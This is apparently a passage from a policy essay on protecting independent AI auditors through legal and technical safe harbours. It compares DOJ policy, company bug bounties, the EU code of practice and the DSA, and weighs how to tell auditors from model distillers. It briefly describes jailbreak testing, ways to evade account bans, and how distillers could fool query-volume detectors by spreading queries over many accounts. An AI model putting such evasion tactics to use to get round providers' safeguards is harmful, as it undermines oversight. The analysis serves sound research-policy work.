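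Researchers can also study models with downloadable weights, which don't require an account that someone could suspend. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference? (2026)* argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains models, because their owners reveal too little. It points to publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that let researchers examine the internal workings of open models for free. An open model is often the better choice for a general question, such as why certain jailbreaks work on language models.

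However, the audit group can't use an open model to find out how often ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, gives dangerous medical advice. That depends on OpenAI's own weights, filters and hidden instructions. Downloadable models can also come with conditions. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

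Some restrictions also protect the public. Anthropic blocked biology researchers who had hidden their locations and what they were working on, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had used an automatically generated account and connected from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. Anthropic didn't know whether any of them wanted to make a weapon, but blocking them was still reasonable because the possible harm was enormous and the company couldn't wait for proof.

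Auditors who disguise their tests do some of the same things as malicious users, so a company that takes the risk of biological weapons seriously will sometimes block an honest auditor. This overlap justifies caution about a small number of very dangerous subjects, but not a ban on testing whether a model treats people differently by race, or a suspension without explanation or a way to appeal.

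## What would protect auditors without protecting extractors?

Auditors need protection from legal claims and from losing their accounts. The protections available in 2026 mostly concern legal claims, and mostly help people who look for security flaws rather than dangerous answers. Model owners risk more by promising to keep accounts open than by promising not to sue. A distiller in Hangzhou, for example, would gain a great deal from guaranteed access but little from a promise not to sue, because an American court could hardly reach it.

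### Who grants protection, and from what

The table compares five kinds of protection. A bug bounty is a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

| Protection | Who grants it | What it blocks | Who qualifies | Does it keep the account open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | The AI company | That company's own lawsuits | People who follow its rules for reporting flaws | No |
| Bug bounty | The AI company | The same, if the terms include such a promise | People who report a listed type of flaw | No |
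| Researcher-access programme | The AI company | Usually nothing | Applicants the company accepts | Only while they follow its policies |
| 2022 charging policy | The US Justice Department | Federal anti-hacking charges | Good-faith security researchers, invited or not | No |
| Statutory immunity | A legislature | Whichever claims the statute lists | Anyone who meets its conditions | Only if the statute requires it |

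In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, the anti-hacking statute. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

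Under the same policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms doesn't justify a charge by itself, and neither does creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. That should reassure the university audit group if it poses as teenagers, but less so after a ban, because the department still pursues people who have no authorization at all.

The policy also fits AI research imperfectly, because biased answers may not count as a security flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy doesn't affect private lawsuits either, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out. The EFF's criticism, reposted as *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022), adds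 that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader than the federal one.

A statute could bind companies as well as prosecutors. Belgium has protected good-faith security researchers this way since 2023. Researchers must do only what is necessary to prove a flaw, report it quickly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's consent before publishing. American law has only narrow provisions, such as the section 1201 exemption. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) observed that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

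### The proposal for two safe harbours

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, which they called a legal and a technical safe harbour. Both would cover good-faith research into any behaviour of a model, including behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. More specifically, it would:

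- make no claim under section 1201 for getting around technical protections
- treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws
- waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that research only
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or their privacy.

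The most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. Researchers who claimed the protection would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This would make the legal safe harbour unattractive to distillers, because a rival claiming to be an auditor would probably have to disclose its records to show that it hadn't trained on the model's answers.

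Immunity from suit does little for the audit group if the company can still close its account. If Anthropic promised not to sue the group but suspended it after 100,000 of its 200,000 queries, the group would be safe from a claim over the work it had done, but the audit would be only half finished. If the group came back under a new name, its legal position would be uncertain, because it would cite the promise that its research was authorized and Anthropic would cite the notice withdrawing permission. In *Power Ventures*, the court gave effect to Facebook's explicit withdrawal of permission, though Facebook had made no earlier promise to Power.

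The technical safe harbour is meant to solve this problem. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate researchers it had suspended by mistake. It could not limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its business.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, government bodies or nonprofits could decide who gets this protection, instead of the company. Each organisation would give API keys to its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing and data with researchers, could help choose the organisations.

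They also sketch a way to review suspensions:

1. Researchers register their names, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. When the company's system flags an account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend the account.
3. If they find one, they check whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the queries match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
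4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must give the institution its reasons. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed period such as 30 days.

This would be much better than a suspension without explanation. But the company still decides first, and it could update the model during a 30-day appeal, which would spoil the audit. A company could also choose only friendly institutions as partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

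The more recent *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes safe harbours against both lawsuits and suspensions, with conditions instead of blanket immunity. It describes the legal protection as covering "authorized safety testing", which could leave out the uninvited researchers who need it most.

### What companies have adopted

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. The clearest progress since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne published standard terms for AI research. Companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers who are sued by others (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance adds that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good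 faith and can't remove the protection retroactively.

Researchers can rely on these terms without a personal invitation, but only if the company has adopted them, which is optional even for HackerOne's customers. The terms cover only systems that the company owns or controls, and adopting them doesn't add systems to the company's programme. The announced promises don't include keeping researchers' accounts open.

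Anthropic promises not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The same policy invites people to email jailbreaks to the company, but doesn't promise to protect the people who run the tests that find them. The audit group couldn't comply anyway, because the policy forbids researchers to keep the data they collect or to use tools that generate substantial traffic.

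Anthropic also runs a public bounty through HackerOne. The version of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. It also gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, which both HackerOne and Longpre's team advise against. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in separate schemes, including one that offered up to $25,000 for a method that worked across many topics (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

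In early 2024, OpenAI went further. After reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though they still found the scope ambiguous. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks, which the company tests in private campaigns, but covers ways to evade a ban or make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. A suspended auditor could therefore earn a reward for reporting a way around the suspension, but the announcement doesn't give permission to use it to finish the audit. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* does test jailbreaks, but participants have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The reward programme for AI flaws that Google launched in October 2025 also left out jailbreaks.

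Researcher-access programmes offer money more than protection. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and other research organisations can apply to OpenAI for up to $1,000 in credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. At two cents an answer, the maximum would pay for 50,000 answers, a quarter of the group's audit. OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming among the subjects it wants to support, but participants must still follow its usage policies, and anyone it suspends must appeal to OpenAI itself. Anthropic says its similar programme for safety and alignment research gives free credits but no access to unreleased models.

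### What EU and US rules give outside evaluators

The strongest promise to evaluators is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the reasoning traces and, where they exist, versions with fewer safety measures. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

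The code therefore protects evaluators' legal position and accounts, and gives them access to the reasoning traces that companies hide from ordinary customers. But it does not cover uninvited research, because the company publishes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants. A company can also withhold access if it can show that its model is no riskier than one already known to be safe. The code concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so the audit group might qualify to test for weapons advice and still have no protection when it tests for racial bias.

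The EU's Digital Services Act has a better way of choosing researchers, because a national regulator approves them and the company can't reject a critic. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must keep the data secure, publish their results free of charge and be independent of commercial interests, which would rule out a rival AI company.

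Article 40 covers research that the platform hasn't invited, but it grants access to data and gives no clear right to test a model by sending it 200,000 new prompts. It applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A separate rule in the article covers data that is publicly visible on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting such data. The fine shows that a regulator can act against terms of service that block research when a statute gives researchers a right of access.

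American measures give outsiders much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to admit any. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees, not customers who test a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers but gives uninvited testers no immunity. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Maldonado wants H.R. 8283 to include an exception for security testing, but it would limit only that bill's sanctions.

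### Where to draw the line

A company or regulator that protects auditors' accounts needs a way to decide who is an auditor. Each of the obvious tests would admit some distillers and exclude some honest researchers.

| Test | How a distiller could pass | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Research purpose | Submit a plan to measure the model's programming skill, then train on the answers | A commercial audit firm, or a group that also wants to build a harm detector |
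| Low query volume | Spread the queries over thousands of accounts | Anyone who measures a rare fault |
| No competing training | Promise not to train, then do it in private | A university that also develops language models |
| Secure storage of answers | Copy the answers before locking them away | A small group without secure systems, or one that wants others to check its data |
| Disclosure to the developer | Report a few minor jailbreaks as cover | A group that fears the developer will delay publication |
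| Registration | Recruit a real academic or set up a front institute | An anonymous researcher, or a group that needs accounts the developer can't recognise |

Query volume is the worst of these tests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a detector for groups of accounts that ask unusually similar questions and tried it on real chat records. Harmless groups that ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts set off the detector in 79–80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

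*Let Them Steal* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different detector, which flags sessions whose suspicion score reaches 0.60. Simulated researchers who sent long technical questions were never flagged, and 95% of their scores were no higher than 0.53. The average attacker scored 0.86. But each simulated researcher sent only 50 queries, and part of the score rises with session length. That part could add at most 0.07 after 50 queries but, by the same formula, 0.7 after 500. The result is therefore encouraging for researchers who ask a few dozen questions, but it is weak evidence about how the detector would treat someone who asks 200,000.

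A ban on using audit data to train competing models comes closest to what model owners want to prevent. Owners can't observe the training, so the ban is a poor way to decide in advance whose account to protect. It works better as a condition of legal immunity, because an auditor who breaks it loses the immunity if the training is discovered. A university that develops its own models could comply by keeping audit data away from the people who train them.

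Secure storage would be much more effective if the auditor never held most of the answers. A university or public body could run the group's script on its own servers, keep the 200,000 answers there, and release only failure rates and a limited sample for people to label. A distiller would get little from a table of rates, and other researchers could check the audit on the same servers. This would cost money and slow exploratory work, since auditors often decide what to ask next by reading the answers. But unlike the other tests, it would stop a distiller who had already fooled the people checking applications.

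Disclosure to the developer helps get faults fixed, but it does little to identify distillers. The wait before publication also needs a time limit. Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to wait for written notice from the company before they publish, whereas the EU code sets a maximum wait that normally applies.

Registration helps most with false alarms. In the earlier illustration, a company's detector blocked 60 of 200 auditors and 45 of 50 distillers. Suppose 48 of the blocked auditors had registered, and five of the blocked distillers had registered under false identities. If a reviewer cleared all 48 auditors and caught three of the five impostors, the company would wrongly block 12 auditors instead of 60, and only two more distillers would get through.

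A company with a list of auditors' API keys could give those accounts unusually careful answers. A trusted university could hold the list instead and confirm a registration only after the company had flagged the account. An audit group could then pose as teenagers without telling the company in advance. This arrangement could also protect researchers who want to stay anonymous, provided they trust the university.

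The two safe harbours can have different tests. Legal immunity could be available to anyone who follows the rules on training, storage and disclosure, registered or not, because a distiller would gain little from it. Protection from suspension is more valuable to a distiller, so requiring registration and independent review for it is reasonable.

### The harm detector

The audit group's detector is the hardest case because the group trains a model on another model's answers. A flat ban on such training would forbid the detector, but an exception for all research models would let a distiller avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a research project.

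One way to separate auditors from extractors is by what their trained models can produce. The detector marks each answer as harmful or harmless, which is at most one bit, so the labels for all 200,000 answers contain at most 25 kilobytes. At 300 words each, the answers contain 60 million words, and a rival that trains on them gets a model that can write similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept part of this distinction by allowing customers to train some classifiers.

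But a rival could use a classifier to score its own model's answers, then train the model to earn higher scores. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way. Labels written by people would keep Claude's judgement out of the group's detector. At ten cents a label, a sample of 5,000 would cost $500, which most universities could afford. Finding people to label answers in less common languages would be harder.

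A workable exception could therefore cover a model that only labels or scores harmful content and learns from human labels, provided the group releases it without the raw answers. Without the limit to harmful content, a distiller could build a "classifier" that grades code and use it to train a rival programming model. A rival could still use the group's detector to make its own model refuse more harmful requests, but the public has little reason to prevent that.

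Longpre and colleagues' draft waives the terms of service only for research into the system's behaviour. Training a detector to sort the audit's results probably qualifies, but releasing the detector to other researchers might not. A company that adopts the draft should say which of these it allows.

### The companies' objections

The objection about impersonation is serious, given Anthropic's experience with fraudulent education accounts. Making universities responsible for their researchers' keys would help, since a company could trace a suspicious campaign to one institution. But if the company then cut off the whole institution, one impostor could stop dozens of honest projects. Suspending only the keys involved and giving the university a short deadline to investigate would be fairer.

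Companies also worry that auditors will obtain dangerous information, but a technical safe harbour doesn't require a company to turn off its filters. It only stops the company from closing a registered researcher's account for trying to get past them. For the most dangerous subjects, companies already use stricter schemes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers but still blocks help with weapons. Applicants to its *Trusted Access for Biology Research* must name someone to monitor insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Those conditions are sensible for research on pathogens but would be excessive for an audit of racial bias.

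Reviewing researchers costs money. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for free credits, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups study how people use Claude, and its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. But in that pilot the company had to protect the privacy of real users in about 250,000 conversations for each group, whereas the audit group writes its own prompts, so its answers contain no other customer's data. Auditors can also pay for their queries. Under the scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketched, staff would need to review only registrations whose accounts the system had flagged.

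The last worry is that auditors will leak trade secrets, and Longpre and colleagues concede that wider access makes this harder to control. But keeping an auditor's account open reveals nothing that other customers can't see. Giving auditors hidden instructions or full reasoning traces is riskier and justifies some review before publication. Anthropic's pilot is a reasonable model for that review. The company could check the findings for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and help with misuse, but it couldn't block them for being inconvenient. In each study, it altered or removed less than 5% of the categories, only ones that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. An auditor who tests safeguards would lose more from such edits than the pilot's researchers did, so the audit group would need at least the right to publish how often the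 safeguards failed.
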